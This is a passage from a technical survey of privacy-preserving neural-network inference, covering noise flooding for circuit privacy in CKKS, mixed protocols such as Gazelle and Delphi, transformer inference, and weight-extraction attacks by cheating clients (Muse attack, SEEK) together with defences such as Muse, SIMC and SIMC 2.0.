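Kluczniak and Santato prove that flooding can make CKKS circuit-private. Their version runs the computation as usual, adds a fresh encryption of zero, and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

8 · √n · 2^(λ/2) · T_max

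where n is the number of coefficients in each ciphertext polynomial. T_max is an upper limit on the error that any circuit in a chosen class could produce. The noise is exponential in the security parameter: two more bits of security double it. The loss of precision, in bits, is the logarithm of this number:

λ/2 + 3 + log₂ T_max + log₂ √n

At 128-bit security with n = 2¹⁵, the first term is 64 and the last is 7.5. For the simplest model they consider, T_max is about 2¹¹, which brings the total to 85.5 bits. They give these figures for larger models:

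| Depth | Width 1 | Width 8 | Width 32 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 92.5 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 101.0 | 104.6 | 110.5 |
| 3 | 108.1 | 113.5 | 118.8 | 127.5 |

The flooding noise overwrites the lowest digits of the scaled whole numbers that CKKS uses to represent fractions. To return 20 accurate bits in even the least demanding case, the server would need a scale of about 2¹⁰⁶ for the final result. A larger scale requires larger ciphertexts, which slow the computation.

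The table covers only very small models. In the formula behind it, depth is the degree of the polynomial that the server computes, and a single ReLU in Orion has degree 6,075. The figures cannot simply be extended that far, because the analysis models CKKS with only additions and multiplications, while real systems also rescale and bootstrap, which changes how errors grow. The overhead of flooding for a network such as ResNet-20 is therefore still unknown.

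Kluczniak and Santato also show that the noise cannot be much smaller. They construct an efficient attacker for the game, using two polynomials that agree on the chosen input but accumulate different errors. The attacker's advantage falls only as the inverse square of the added noise, so λ bits of security require about λ/2 bits of noise, minus a term that depends on the size of the messages and the fresh errors. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ only in the terms smaller than λ/2. One of their aims was to reduce the noise by measuring leakage more finely than earlier proofs had, but the noise required is still exponential in λ.

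The lower bound applies to a strict definition in which the attacker picks both circuits and only has to tell them apart somewhat better than by guessing. A real client does not choose the server's weights, and learning them is much harder than telling two chosen circuits apart. A provider that used less noise would no longer be covered by the proof, but the bound does not show that its clients could then recover the model.

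In other respects, the game may understate the risk to the server. The attacker gets one returned ciphertext, while a paying client may get thousands, and averaging over many answers tends to weaken random noise. Kluczniak and Santato account for the number of queries in a related analysis of encryption with several keys, where going from one query to 1,024 adds about five bits of noise.

If the server fitted T_max to its own network, the amount of flooding noise would be a clue about that network. Peng had already asked in 2019 whether the amount of noise might need protection. To avoid this leak, the server has to set T_max to the worst case for a whole class of circuits, and the client may still learn something about that class, such as its multiplicative depth. A provider can hide its network's depth by choosing a class of much deeper circuits, but the larger T_max adds overhead.

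Multikey encryption allows computation on ciphertexts made under different keys, so the server can encrypt its weights under its own key and combine them with the client's encrypted scan. The server then removes its own layer of encryption, a step called partial decryption, and the client removes the other. This might seem to avoid the problems above, and many cryptographers believed it would need less noise because the weights are encrypted throughout.

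Kluczniak and Santato call the belief that multikey computation alone guarantees circuit privacy a "myth". The server's partial decryption carries noise from the computation, just as an ordinary ciphertext does, and hiding it takes about as much added noise. For two parties and one query, they calculate 81 bits of this flooding noise at 128-bit security, and they prove a matching exponential lower bound for this case too. An earlier paper on multikey CKKS recommends only that the flooding noise have a larger variance than the standard error. Kluczniak and Santato worry that such advice leads developers to choose far too little noise.

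### Leftovers in the decrypted message

Noise flooding does not remove leaks that are in the message itself. A CKKS ciphertext has thousands of slots, and the network's answer may need only a few. The other slots can hold values left over from the server's computation.

A sum of two products shows how this happens. Suppose the server has the row (w₁x₁, w₂x₂, 0, 0) and wants w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It rotates the row by one place and adds the result to the original:

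(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, w₂x₂, 0, w₁x₁)

The first slot holds the sum the client should receive. The second and fourth hold the separate products, which the client should not see but will find when it decrypts the row.

OpenFHE's *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption* describe this problem in two of the library's functions, one that adds up slots and one that multiplies two lists and adds up the products, which is the basic operation of a linear layer. The notes make application developers responsible for clearing the extra slots. A developer can clear them by multiplying the row by (1, 0, 0, 0), which uses up a level. With BFV, the developer can instead fill them with random numbers. Doing this in CKKS would need much larger random numbers and would be inefficient.

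Even a single slot or number can reveal how the server computed it if the encoding is poorly chosen. Peng found that SEAL's integer encoder wrote numbers as polynomials based on their binary digits, so that 1 became 1, 2 became x and 3 became x + 1. Adding 1 and 3 gives x + 2, while adding 2 and 2 gives 2x. Both decode to 4, but the client can see which sum the server computed. Peng did not find this problem in SEAL's batch encoder, which packs numbers into slots, and advised treating the integer encoder as a demonstration tool.

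### What libraries and inference systems provide

Several of the main FHE libraries do not provide circuit privacy by default. Peng reported in 2019 that SEAL had no interface for noise flooding, and that designing the noise required expertise that most users lack. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* (2022) says that neither SEAL nor Lattigo, another popular library, provides circuit privacy. The security policy of Poulpy, a library for lattice-based encryption, says that circuit privacy is not guaranteed without additional techniques, and that other FHE libraries have similar limits. A company that builds an inference service on such a library has to add the protection itself.

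OpenFHE's noise flooding option for CKKS adds noise during decryption to protect the client's key when the client shares decrypted results. The client decrypts the results itself, so this noise cannot hide the server's weights from the client. Researchers do not always turn this option on. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) uses OpenFHE's default CKKS mode for its demonstrations and says that anyone who releases decrypted results should follow the library's guidance on flooding.

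The omission also affects comparisons between inference systems. In *XONN*, Riazi, Samragh and colleagues (2019) examine Gazelle, a mixed protocol that uses BFV for its linear layers, and state that plain BFV lacks circuit privacy. Gazelle's designers proposed two remedies, flooding and two-party decryption, but used neither in the implementation they timed.

Riazi and colleagues estimated what flooding would add. The ciphertext modulus, which sets how much room there is for noise, would have to grow from 60 to 180 bits, and the number of coefficients from 2,048 to 8,192. That would make the homomorphic part of Gazelle 3 to 3.6 times slower. Total time would rise less, because Gazelle also spends time on other steps:

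| Network | Without flooding (seconds) | With flooding, estimated (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.81 | 1.16–1.27 |
| Small color pictures (CIFAR-10) | 12.9 | 15.48–16.25 |

XONN competes with Gazelle, and the correction increases XONN's speed advantage. On the digit network, XONN took 0.15 seconds, 7.7 times faster than the corrected Gazelle and 5.4 times faster than the original. Still, the estimate suggests that flooding is practical in an exact scheme when each encrypted computation is short. In a mixed protocol, the server computes only one linear layer on each ciphertext, so the noise grows little.

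Recent CKKS systems differ in what they try to hide. *mmFHE* (2026), which measures vital signs by radar, lists its neural network's weights among the public parameters. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) protects private values by adding random masks to the messages. Its security argument uses rounded numbers and treats the CKKS error as a matter of accuracy, so it seems to leave open what the error might reveal.

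Flooding also has a limit that adding more noise does not remove. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* notes that its proof holds only if the client generates its keys honestly and the server starts from freshly encrypted inputs. A malicious client could break either condition. *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE from Information-Theoretic Principles*, by Döttling and Dujmovic, gives a construction that provides circuit privacy against such a client. The claim in *Private Collection Matching Protocols* that no known mechanism does this is therefore too strong as a statement about theory. The inference systems described so far do not use the construction.

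In the clearest practical demonstration of a leak, Peng used SEAL without flooding for a protocol in which two parties check whether they have chosen the same number. The party with the key followed every step of the protocol and still recovered the other party's number.

A neural network is a much harder target. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* leaves out flooding because of its cost. It argues that practical attacks through noise are limited because the functions it computes are deep and complex, and the server's data is much larger than the noise could hold. Both reasons also apply to a network with millions of weights, but the second limits only how much one answer can reveal, and a client can send many queries. None of these works reports an attack that recovered a neural network's weights from the noise in returned ciphertexts.

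## Inference shared layer by layer: Gazelle, Delphi and their successors

In a mixed protocol, the server returns a ciphertext to the client after every linear layer. The client takes part in the whole computation, so the server has to hide every intermediate result from it.

Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan (2018) chose this design for Gazelle because linear layers and activations suit different tools. The number of multiplications in a linear layer grows roughly with the square of the input size, and homomorphic encryption lets the server do them without sending anything. The number of activations grows only in proportion to the input size, so garbled circuits can handle them without sending too much data. Gazelle computes ReLU exactly, so the provider does not have to retrain its network with polynomial activations. On a small network for handwritten digits, Gazelle took 30 milliseconds,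 while CryptoNets took 297.5 seconds.

### One layer in small numbers

Suppose a linear layer has two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 5

y₂ = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1

As in the earlier examples, arithmetic is modulo 100, and 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. The client's input is (4, 7), so the pre-activations are 31 and −12, and ReLU should turn them into 31 and 0. Neither party should see these results.

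The client encrypts (4, 7) and sends the ciphertext. The server applies its weights and biases, which gives it an encryption of (31, 88) that it cannot read. It then picks two random masks, 58 and 17, subtracts them under encryption, modulo 100, and returns the result. The client decrypts this to get (73, 71), its shares of the pre-activations. The server keeps the masks as its own shares.

For the activation, the server prepares a garbled circuit and the client evaluates it. The client enters its shares, and the server enters its masks and two new ones, 40 and 85. The circuit works modulo 100. For the first output, it adds 73 and 58 to get 31, which counts as positive because it is below 50, so ReLU keeps it. The circuit then subtracts the new mask, 40, and the client receives 91. For the second output, 71 and 17 add up to 88, which counts as negative, so ReLU replaces it with 0. The circuit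 then subtracts 85, and the client receives 15.

| Stage | Client sees | Server's masks | Hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the linear layer | 73, 71 | 58, 17 | 31, 88 |
| After the activation | 91, 15 | 40, 85 | 31, 0 |

The client encrypts (91, 15) and sends it to the server, which adds (40, 85) under encryption. The server now has an encryption of (31, 0) and can start on the next layer. Because this step gives the server a new ciphertext with very little noise, a deeper network does not need larger encryption parameters. Juvekar and colleagues compare the step to an interactive form of bootstrapping.

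The 73 tells the client nothing about the 31. The server picks each mask r from 0 to 99 with equal probability, so for any pre-activation y and any number v,

P(y − r = v) = P(r = y − v) = 1/100

If different weights had made the pre-activation 32, a mask of 59 would have given the same 73, and the server was just as likely to pick 59 as 58. The same argument applies to the 91 and the 15, so the client cannot tell that the second activation was zero. A simulator could produce all four numbers by drawing them at random.

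The server needs new masks for every query, because reusing them would expose the weights. If the client sent (5, 7) next and the server subtracted 58 again, the client would decrypt 76 rather than the earlier 73, and the difference, 3, is one of the weights.

After the last layer, the parties can use MPC to find the highest score, so that the client learns only the class label. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) describes this version.

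### The guarantee for the weights

A client that follows the protocol learns nothing about the weights' values beyond what it can infer from the answer, provided that the homomorphic part is circuit private and the MPC part is secure. Chen and Fan state the condition on the client explicitly, saying that the guarantee holds if both parties are semi-honest.

The mask hides the message in the returned ciphertext but may not hide the ciphertext's noise, so Juvekar and colleagues also require circuit privacy, which they call function privacy. Riazi and colleagues found that the Gazelle implementation used for the published timings did not provide it.

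Juvekar and colleagues add that the server must also mask the unused slots, which can hold partial sums left by one of Gazelle's simpler methods for multiplying by a matrix.

EncFormer, the mixed protocol by Zhu and colleagues, uses a larger mask. The server draws it from the full range of the ciphertext modulus, not just the range of the messages, so the mask also hides the CKKS error in the decrypted value. Their security theorem assumes that CKKS is semantically secure and does not list circuit privacy as a condition. The argument for the masking step covers only the value that the client decrypts, so it seems to leave open whether the rest of the ciphertext contains information about the weights.

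### Delphi's preparation phase

In Gazelle, the client waits while the server computes on ciphertexts. *Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020) moves this work into a preparation phase that can run before the client has an input. The server already knows its weights, so it can apply them to random numbers in advance and correct for the real input later.

The first output of the layer above is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 5. During preparation, the client picks two random numbers, 61 and 20, and sends them encrypted to the server. Under encryption, the server computes 3 × 61 + 2 × 20, which is 23 modulo 100, and subtracts its own random number, 58. The client decrypts the result, 65, and stores it. The server also sends the garbled circuits for the activations at this stage.

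When the client has its input (4, 7), it subtracts its random numbers and sends (43, 87). The server computes 3 × 43 + 2 × 87 + 5, which is 8 modulo 100, and adds 58 to get 66. The client's 65 and the server's 66 add up to 131, or 31 modulo 100, which is the correct pre-activation. In general, with client randomness r and server randomness s,

(Wr − s) + (W(x − r) + b + s) = Wx + b

The first bracket is the client's share and the second is the server's. The server computes its share with ordinary arithmetic, because (43, 87) is already masked and needs no encryption. In later layers, the garbled circuit subtracts the client's stored random numbers from the activations, and the server receives the masked result as its next input.

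The guarantee for the weights is the same as in Gazelle. The 65 is uniformly random because of the server's 58, and circuit privacy still matters because the client decrypts a ciphertext that the server computed with its weights. Delphi also replaces some ReLUs with quadratic polynomials, which are more efficient to compute on shares. With all these changes, Mishra and colleagues report answers 22 times faster than the best earlier system.

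Each set of random numbers and garbled circuits works for only one query, so a busy service has to keep preparing new ones. According to Batool, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *SwiftSNNI*, this preparation is still a heavy burden in practice. Their scheduler prepares for future requests while the server answers current ones, and it reduced the average delay by up to 97% compared with a simpler parallel system.

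### Secret sharing or garbled circuits throughout

Some protocols use secret sharing for the linear layers as well, multiplying with the random triples described earlier. The client then receives the weights in masked form. If a weight is 3 and its random mask is 82, the client sees 85, but it was equally likely to see any other value.

Diaa and colleagues describe how CrypTen computes ReLU. The parties convert their shares of a number into shares of its bits. The leading bit gives the sign, which they convert back into an ordinary shared number, 1 for positive or 0 for negative. They then multiply the original number by this result, so 31 stays 31 and −12 becomes 0. The conversion to bits accounts for most of the communication rounds.

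Diaa and colleagues avoid the conversion by training the network with polynomials in place of ReLU. They also found a way to evaluate a polynomial of any degree in one round. If the parties hold shares x₀ and x₁ of x, then

x² = x₀² + 2x₀x₁ + x₁²

and higher powers expand in the same way. Each party can compute the powers of its own share alone. Only the mixed products need communication, and the parties can compute all of them at the same time. The coefficients of the polynomial are public, so the client knows exactly which activation function the network uses.

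During inference, these protocols do not send the client any ciphertext computed from the weights, so circuit privacy is not an issue at that stage. It can become one during preparation, because the parties need triples. MiniONN (2017) generates them with lattice-based homomorphic encryption. Diaa and colleagues built their system on software that assumes a trusted dealer, but note that the client and server could make the triples themselves with existing protocols.

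XONN, by Riazi and colleagues, runs the whole network as a garbled circuit. It restricts weights to −1 and +1, so each fits in one bit. Multiplying two such numbers then takes one XNOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two input bits are equal and adds almost no computation or communication to a garbled circuit. The client gets the weights only as random strings. However, the provider has to train a network with one-bit weights, and the client has to know the layout of the circuit to evaluate it.

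### What the client learns about the architecture

*Cheetah* (Reagen, Choi and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that its protocol leaks some information about the model. The client takes part in every ReLU and pooling step (pooling merges neighboring values), so it can learn the number of layers and each layer's shape, but not the weights.

Random masks hide the values but not how many there are. In the example above, the client decrypts two numbers after the linear layer, so it knows that the layer has two outputs. It can count the layers by counting how often the server sends it something to decrypt. It can also tell ReLU from max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, because their garbled circuits have different structures. In Delphi, the client learns this during preparation, before its first query.

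Gazelle hides more detail about the linear layers. According to Juvekar and colleagues, the client learns the number of layers and the size of each, but not the filter size, the stride (how far a filter moves at each step) or which layers are convolutional. They say MiniONN also reveals the filter size.

Layer sizes can still help a client guess the rest. Suppose the input is a 28-by-28 picture and the first layer has 2,880 outputs. The layer could be a convolution that produces five 24-by-24 pictures, with a filter five pixels wide moving one pixel at a time. It could also produce twenty 12-by-12 pictures, or be a fully connected layer. A client who knows how people usually design such networks could rule out many possibilities, but can't be sure which is right.

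The architecture can also reveal something about the training data. Rathee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, warn about systems that search automatically for activations to replace with faster ones. The search depends on the private training data, so its result, which the client sees, leaks information about that data. Their own system fixes the architecture without using that data.

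A server could disguise the architecture with padding or dummy layers. Juvekar and colleagues say that Gazelle can hide the exact number and size of layers this way, though it requires more computation. Reagen and colleagues leave it to future work. Neither paper gives a figure for the extra computation. As a rough estimate, doubling the width of every layer would double the activations and quadruple the multiplications in fully connected layers. Some of the extra multiplications might fit into unused ciphertext slots, but every extra activation would need its own garbled circuit.

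A dummy layer could multiply every value by 1 and add 0. Values that have already passed through ReLU are never negative, so another ReLU would leave them unchanged, and (31, 0) would stay (31, 0). The parties would have to exchange all the messages of a real layer for each dummy layer. Making a 20-layer network look like one with 110 layers would take 90 dummy layers.

### Two systems named Cheetah

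Reagen and colleagues' Cheetah speeds up the server's homomorphic computations in Gazelle. It chooses encryption parameters separately for each layer, reorders operations so that noise grows more slowly, and adds a design for a special-purpose chip. It doesn't change Gazelle's communication, so the client learns the same things about the architecture as in Gazelle.

A 2022 system, also named Cheetah, is a new protocol. Akherati and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Homomorphically Encrypted Convolutional Neural Network Without Rotation*, explain that it avoids the slow ciphertext rotations that Gazelle needs. It stores numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and lets polynomial multiplication do the adding. For the input (4, 7) and the weights (3, 2),

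(4 + 7X)(2 + 3X) = 8 + 26X + 21X²

The coefficient of X is 3 × 4 + 2 × 7 = 26, and adding the bias of 5 gives 31. The other coefficients, 8 and 21, are each the product of one input and one weight, so the server has to hide them from the client. This Cheetah returns a separate ciphertext for each output channel of a convolution, so the server sends more data. It computes activations with a method based on oblivious transfer instead of garbled circuits.

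### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to run under a mixed protocol than image classifiers. Their attention step, which relates the tokens of a text to each other, multiplies two matrices that both depend on the client's input. The server therefore has to multiply ciphertexts together, which Gazelle never does. Transformers also use more complicated functions than ReLU: softmax, which turns scores into proportions; GELU, a smooth version of ReLU; and layer normalization, which rescales the values for each token.

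In EncFormer, each transformer layer has four such steps: one softmax, one GELU and two normalizations. The parties must convert the ciphertexts to shares and back at least once for each step. BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers, therefore needs at least 48 of these round trips, and in each one the client decrypts only masked values. For GELU, the server computes two polynomials under encryption. The parties then use MPC to select zero, one of the two polynomials or the input, without learning which was selected.

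EncFormer is an exception to the rule that only the architecture is public, because the client also learns the trained scales and shifts of layer normalization. Zhu and colleagues simplify this operation so that each party can apply it to its own share without communicating, which requires the client to know these values. The algorithm lists them as public inputs. BERT-base's 12 layers contain 36,864 of them, out of about 110 million parameters.

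Rathee and colleagues go much further and deliberately reveal most of the model. Many providers fine-tune an open-source language model on their own data, so most of the original weights are public. In one version of the system, the provider fine-tunes only the last layers, so the client can run the earlier layers on its own device and the parties use MPC only for the rest. The public layers have to come first because once a value depends on both the client's input and a secret weight, neither party may see it, and every later activation needs MPC.

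Another version uses LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B. A linear layer then computes

XW + (XA)B

The parties can multiply their shares of X by the public W without communicating, so only the multiplications by A and B require communication. If W has 3,200 rows and columns and A and B have width 64, this reduces the number of multiplications that require communication by a factor of 25. In both versions the client knows which open-source model the provider started from and which parts it changed.

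Nimbus, another transformer protocol, sends the client encrypted weights, as Akherati and Zhang describe. This makes the large matrix multiplications more efficient, but it also makes the model's secrecy depend on the encryption. In Gazelle, the client sees masked values that would stay random even if someone broke the encryption. A Nimbus client could keep the encrypted weights and read them if an attack on the encryption became practical later.

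Protocols from 2026 extend the same methods to more complex services. *CryptoGen* generates text one token at a time and stores the attention data from earlier tokens in encrypted form so the parties don't have to recompute it. In *SecureRouter*, the parties use MPC to choose one of the provider's models for each query. The choice stays split into shares, and the parties fetch the chosen model's weights by oblivious transfer.

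A November 2026 review, *From Models to Services*, finds that most evaluations of cryptographic transformer inference stop at models the size of BERT. It names two systems that ran models with 7 billion weights, BumbleBee, which works between a client and a server, and PUMA, which uses three parties and needs about five minutes per token. The review says that in the two-party setting the client learns nothing about the weights. This holds only if the client follows the protocol, which EncFormer, *SecureRouter* and *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* all still assume.

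## Clients that break the rules: the Muse and SEEK attacks and the defences against them

The masks in a mixed protocol prevent the client from reading intermediate values, but not from changing them. In the worked example of Gazelle, the client held 73 and the server 58 as shares of a pre-activation of 31. If the client enters 75 into the garbled circuit, the circuit computes with 33. The server doesn't notice, because its own share is still 58 and the client's share could have been any number from 0 to 99. Chen and Fan point out that the encryption that protects an honest client's data also hides these changes.

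The client still does not know the 31, only that the value is now 2 higher, but it can watch how the change affects the answer. This gives it much more influence than a user of an ordinary prediction service, who can choose only the input. Chen and Fan model the cheating client as a user with extra inputs: one shift for every number that enters an activation and another for every number that leaves it. With a 28-by-28 picture and a first layer of 2,880 outputs, an ordinary user chooses 784 numbers. The client of a mixed protocol can choose another 5,760 at the first activation alone.

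Srinivasan and colleagues explain that activations normally make a network hard to copy, because each ReLU erases some information about the layer before it. A client that can shift the values going into a ReLU can partly control which information is erased.

This doesn't contradict the security proofs of Gazelle or Delphi, which cover only clients that follow every step.

### What the two attacks recovered

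Srinivasan and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in 2021, in the same paper as Muse, their protocol for stopping it. The attacker only needs to be a client of a service that splits intermediate values into shares and returns the score for every class. Their slides list six such systems, including Gazelle, Delphi, MiniONN and CrypTFlow2. The attack makes the network behave like a linear system, so the attacker can work out the weights from enough inputs and outputs. It needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack on an ordinary prediction service.

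Chen and Fan report that the attack worked on networks up to ten layers deep, compared with four for the strongest earlier attack that solves for the weights directly. They say it needs 1/n_c queries per weight, where n_c appears to be the number of classes. This makes sense because each query returns one score per class, and each score can determine one unknown. At that rate, a ten-class network with a million weights would take about 100,000 queries.

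The attack also recovers the exact weights, which is impossible against an ordinary service. The best possible result there is what Chen and Fan call "functionally equivalent extraction", a copy that always gives the same answers but may have different weights. For example, the networks 3·ReLU(2x) and 6·ReLU(x) give the same answer for every x, so an ordinary user can't tell which one the server has. But if a malicious client adds 1 to the pre-activation when x is 1, the first network gives 9 and the second gives 12.

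SEEK, Chen and Fan's 2022 attack, works even when the provider returns only the class label, which contains far less information than a list of scores. It borrows an idea from attacks on hardware, in which the attacker disturbs a calculation and checks whether the result changes. Each test has a yes-or-no outcome, so small numerical errors do not build up from layer to layer, and the attack works on networks of any depth.

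They tested SEEK on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million weights and biases:

| | Muse attack | SEEK |
|---|---|---|
| What the service returns | Score for every class | Class label only |
| Depth | Up to 10 layers | No limit |
| Queries per weight | 1 divided by the number of classes | 45.8 on average |
| What the attacker gets | Exact weights | Weights with an average relative error of 0.004% |

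The error for biases was smaller still, at 0.0007%. Both are well below Chen and Fan's headline figure of 0.03%. Errors in the weights tended to be larger in layers closer to the output.

The attacker cannot fully determine the last layer, because adding the same number to every class's score never changes the label. This hardly helps the provider, since the attacker's copy still gives the same labels as the original model.

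The number of queries is a more serious obstacle. At 45.8 queries for each of 11.7 million parameters, copying the whole network would take about 536 million queries. Even at one query per second, which would be fast for a mixed protocol on a network of this size, this would take 17 years. Chen and Fan note that the attack can recover each layer independently, so many clients could share the work, but the provider would have many chances to notice them. They tested a standard PyTorch version of the network and give no running times for a cryptographic protocol. Real protocols also round numbers to a fixed precision, which might make the errors larger than those they measured.

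The Muse attack is more practical than SEEK against a small network that returns scores. SEEK matters mainly because it shows that hiding the scores is not a complete defence.

### Which designs are exposed

The weakness comes from giving the client shares of intermediate values that it must hand back, and doesn't depend much on the details of the network. Chen and Fan expect SEEK to work in essentially the same way for other piecewise linear activations, such as leaky ReLU, and with some adjustment for swish, which is nearly linear over part of its range. Returning each layer's values in a secret order would only multiply the attacker's work by a constant factor.

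Private inference can avoid these attacks by using either FHE with bootstrapping or garbled circuits for the whole network, as in XONN. Both use a fixed number of messages however deep the network is, so the client can't change a value halfway through.

In a garbled circuit, unlike in FHE, the client handles the intermediate values, but in a form that is hard to tamper with. The client holds one random string per wire, and to change a bit it would need the other string for that wire. If the strings are 128 bits long, it has practically no chance of guessing the other one. Secret shares are easier to tamper with because any number is a valid share of some value.

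### The client-malicious model

General MPC protocols that withstand malicious parties already existed when the Muse attack appeared, but they were slow. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore defined a weaker goal, security in the client-malicious model, in which the server follows the protocol but the client may do anything.

Security in this model means that a cheating client gains only what it could have gained from the trusted third party. The client can pick a different input or make the server stop before giving an answer. Anything else it tries must have the same effect as one of these.

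The weaker goal makes the protocol more efficient because only the client has to prove that it is following the protocol. The server can hold a secret key for checking the client's messages, and the client doesn't need one for checking the server's.

Under the model, a client may choose any inputs. The attack by Xue and colleagues manipulates predictions through chosen inputs alone, so they use a different defence, which adds noise to the scores.

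### Authenticated shares

The basic defence is to attach a check value, called a tag, to every secret. The server picks a random key α at the start and keeps it to itself. For each intermediate value y, the parties hold shares of both y and its tag, αy. If the client shifts y by δ, it must also shift the tag by αδ to keep the tag correct, and it cannot work out αδ without knowing α.

Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101, the key is 17 and the pre-activation is 31. The tag is 17 × 31 = 527, which is 22 modulo 101.

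| | Client's share | Server's share | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 73 | 59 | 31 |
| Tag | 40 | 83 | 22 |
| Value after the client adds 1 | 74 | 59 | 32 |
| Tag the new value should have | | | 39 |

The tag still adds up to 22, so the check fails. To pass it, the client would have had to add exactly 17 to its share of the tag, and it has one chance in 101 of guessing that number. Real systems use much larger numbers. With a 44-bit prime, a typical size, the chance is around one in 18 trillion.

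The earlier examples used a modulus of 100, which would be a poor choice here. If the key were 16, a client could add 50 to a value and leave the tag unchanged, because 16 × 50 = 800, which is 0 modulo 100. This works for every even key, so it would succeed half the time. A prime modulus prevents it, but computers handle arithmetic modulo a power of two most efficiently, and powers of two have the same flaw as 100. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) adopts a known remedy, computing with s extra bits, which reduces the chance of successful cheating to 2⁻ˢ.

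For linear layers, the server has to compute both Wx and αWx under encryption, which roughly doubles the work.

A client could also cheat in the encryption by using badly formed keys or ciphertexts. In CRISP, the parties generate the client's keys jointly, in a small MPC protocol that withstands a malicious client. The client must also send the server a zero-knowledge proof that each ciphertext is a valid encryption of a number the client knows, without revealing the number. These steps address the two assumptions behind noise flooding that a malicious client could otherwise break.

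### Getting a checked share into a garbled circuit

Tags protect numbers, but the garbled circuit for the activation works on bits. The client normally obtains the strings for its input bits by oblivious transfer, which provides whichever strings the client requests. If the client's share is 73, its bits are 1001001. By requesting the strings for 1001000 instead, the client changes its share to 72, and oblivious transfer cannot detect the change.

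Muse fixes this with a protocol called conditional disclosure of secrets. The client enters its share and its tag, and the server enters what it needs to check them. If the tag is right, the client receives the strings for exactly that share; otherwise it receives nothing it can use. Because the client has only one string per wire, it can't evaluate the garbled circuit on any other input.

Muse is built on Delphi, which does most of its computation before the client has an input, and the new checks fit into that preparation phase. Answering a query takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as in the equivalent semi-honest protocol and uses 1.4 times as much communication. Muse is 13.4 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that withstand malicious clients and sends 2 to 3.6 times less data.

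The preparation requires much more communication, though, which Srinivasan and colleagues put at 20 times Delphi's in their slides. *SIMC 2.0* gives Muse's computation and communication as at least 15 times Delphi's, and Fang and colleagues say about 15 times. These figures probably include preparation, which would explain why they are so much higher than the slowdown of about two for a single answer. A hospital that sends a few scans a day might not mind, since the preparation can run overnight. At a busy service, the preparation would add to the time for every query.

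### SIMC and SIMC 2.0

*SIMC 2.0* reports that about 99% of Muse's communication comes from the activations. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) therefore kept Muse's linear layers and redesigned the rest.

The activation's output needs its own tag before it can enter the next layer. The tag is the output multiplied by the key α, and multiplication is slow in a circuit of AND and XOR gates. SIMC avoids this multiplication by building the tag bit by bit. Suppose the output is 5, which is 101 in binary, and α is 17. The tag is then 17 × 4 + 17 × 1 = 85, with one term for each bit that is 1.

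For every output bit, the server prepares two small ciphertexts, one for the bit being 0 and one for it being 1. Each contains the term for its case minus a random mask, encrypted under the wire's random string for that case. The client has only one of the two strings, so it can decrypt only one ciphertext. The ciphertexts are in a scrambled order, so the client doesn't learn whether the bit is 0 or 1. The client adds up the numbers it decrypts to get its share of the tag, without the circuit doing any multiplication.

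The circuit also produces a tag for the number the client put in. The server can compare this tag with the one from the preceding linear layer, and the two will differ if the client changed its share in between. Muse checks a share before releasing the strings for it, but here the server finds out only after the client has cheated.

Late checking is safe because everything the client sees during the run is masked, so it learns nothing from its changes until it gets the answer. CRISP, which follows SIMC's general structure, puts all the checks into one step before the server releases its share of the answer. The server multiplies each difference between tags by a fresh random number and adds the results. An honest client always produces a total of zero. If the differences are 0, 17 and 0 and the random numbers are 5, 8 and 3, the total is 136, or 35 modulo 101. Since this is not zero, the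 server stops.

*SIMC 2.0* gives formulas for the number of bits that each system sends per ReLU:

Muse: 2dλ + 190κλ + 232κ²

SIMC: 2cλ + 4κλ + 6κ²

Here λ is the security parameter, κ is the number of bits in the modulus, and d and c are the numbers of AND gates. The first term in each formula accounts for the garbled circuit. With λ = 128 and κ = 44, the other terms come to about 190 kilobytes per ReLU for Muse and 4.3 kilobytes for SIMC. A layer with 2,880 ReLUs would need about 547 megabytes in Muse and 12 megabytes in SIMC, in addition to the garbled circuits.

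In Chandran and colleagues' measurements, SIMC sent 23 to 29 times less data than Muse, was up to 11.4 times faster, and even outperformed the best semi-honest system of the time. A second version, SIMC++, moves most of the work into a preparation phase. It takes as long as Muse to answer a query but needs much less preparation.

*SIMC 2.0* speeds up both kinds of layer. ReLU(t) is t multiplied by 1 if t is positive and by 0 otherwise. Choosing between 1 and 0 is the only step that needs a comparison, so SIMC 2.0 keeps just that step in the garbled circuit and does the multiplication outside it, on authenticated shares. This makes the circuit about two-thirds smaller and reduces the data sent for the activations as a whole by a factor of at least 1.3.

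With the linear layers now accounting for more of the running time, SIMC 2.0 also reduces the number of ciphertext rotations. In Gazelle's method, which Muse and SIMC also use, a layer with nᵢ inputs and nₒ outputs needs

log₂(n/nₒ) + nᵢnₒ/n − 1

rotations, where n is the number of slots. For 2,048 inputs, 16 outputs and 8,192 slots, that is 9 + 4 − 1 = 12. The first nine only add up partial results that are in different slots. The parties can skip these, because shares of a sum are the same as sums of shares. The client decrypts the masked partial results and adds them up, and the server does the same with its masks. A new way of arranging the weights removes some of the remaining rotations. Linear layers ran up to 17.4 times faster than in SIMC, and whole networks 2.3 to 4.3 times faster.

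| System | How it handles the activation | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Checks the client's share, then releases the strings for it | 13.4–21 times faster than earlier protocols against malicious clients |
| SIMC | Uses the circuit's output strings as keys to build tags, and checks afterwards | Up to 11.4 times faster than Muse |
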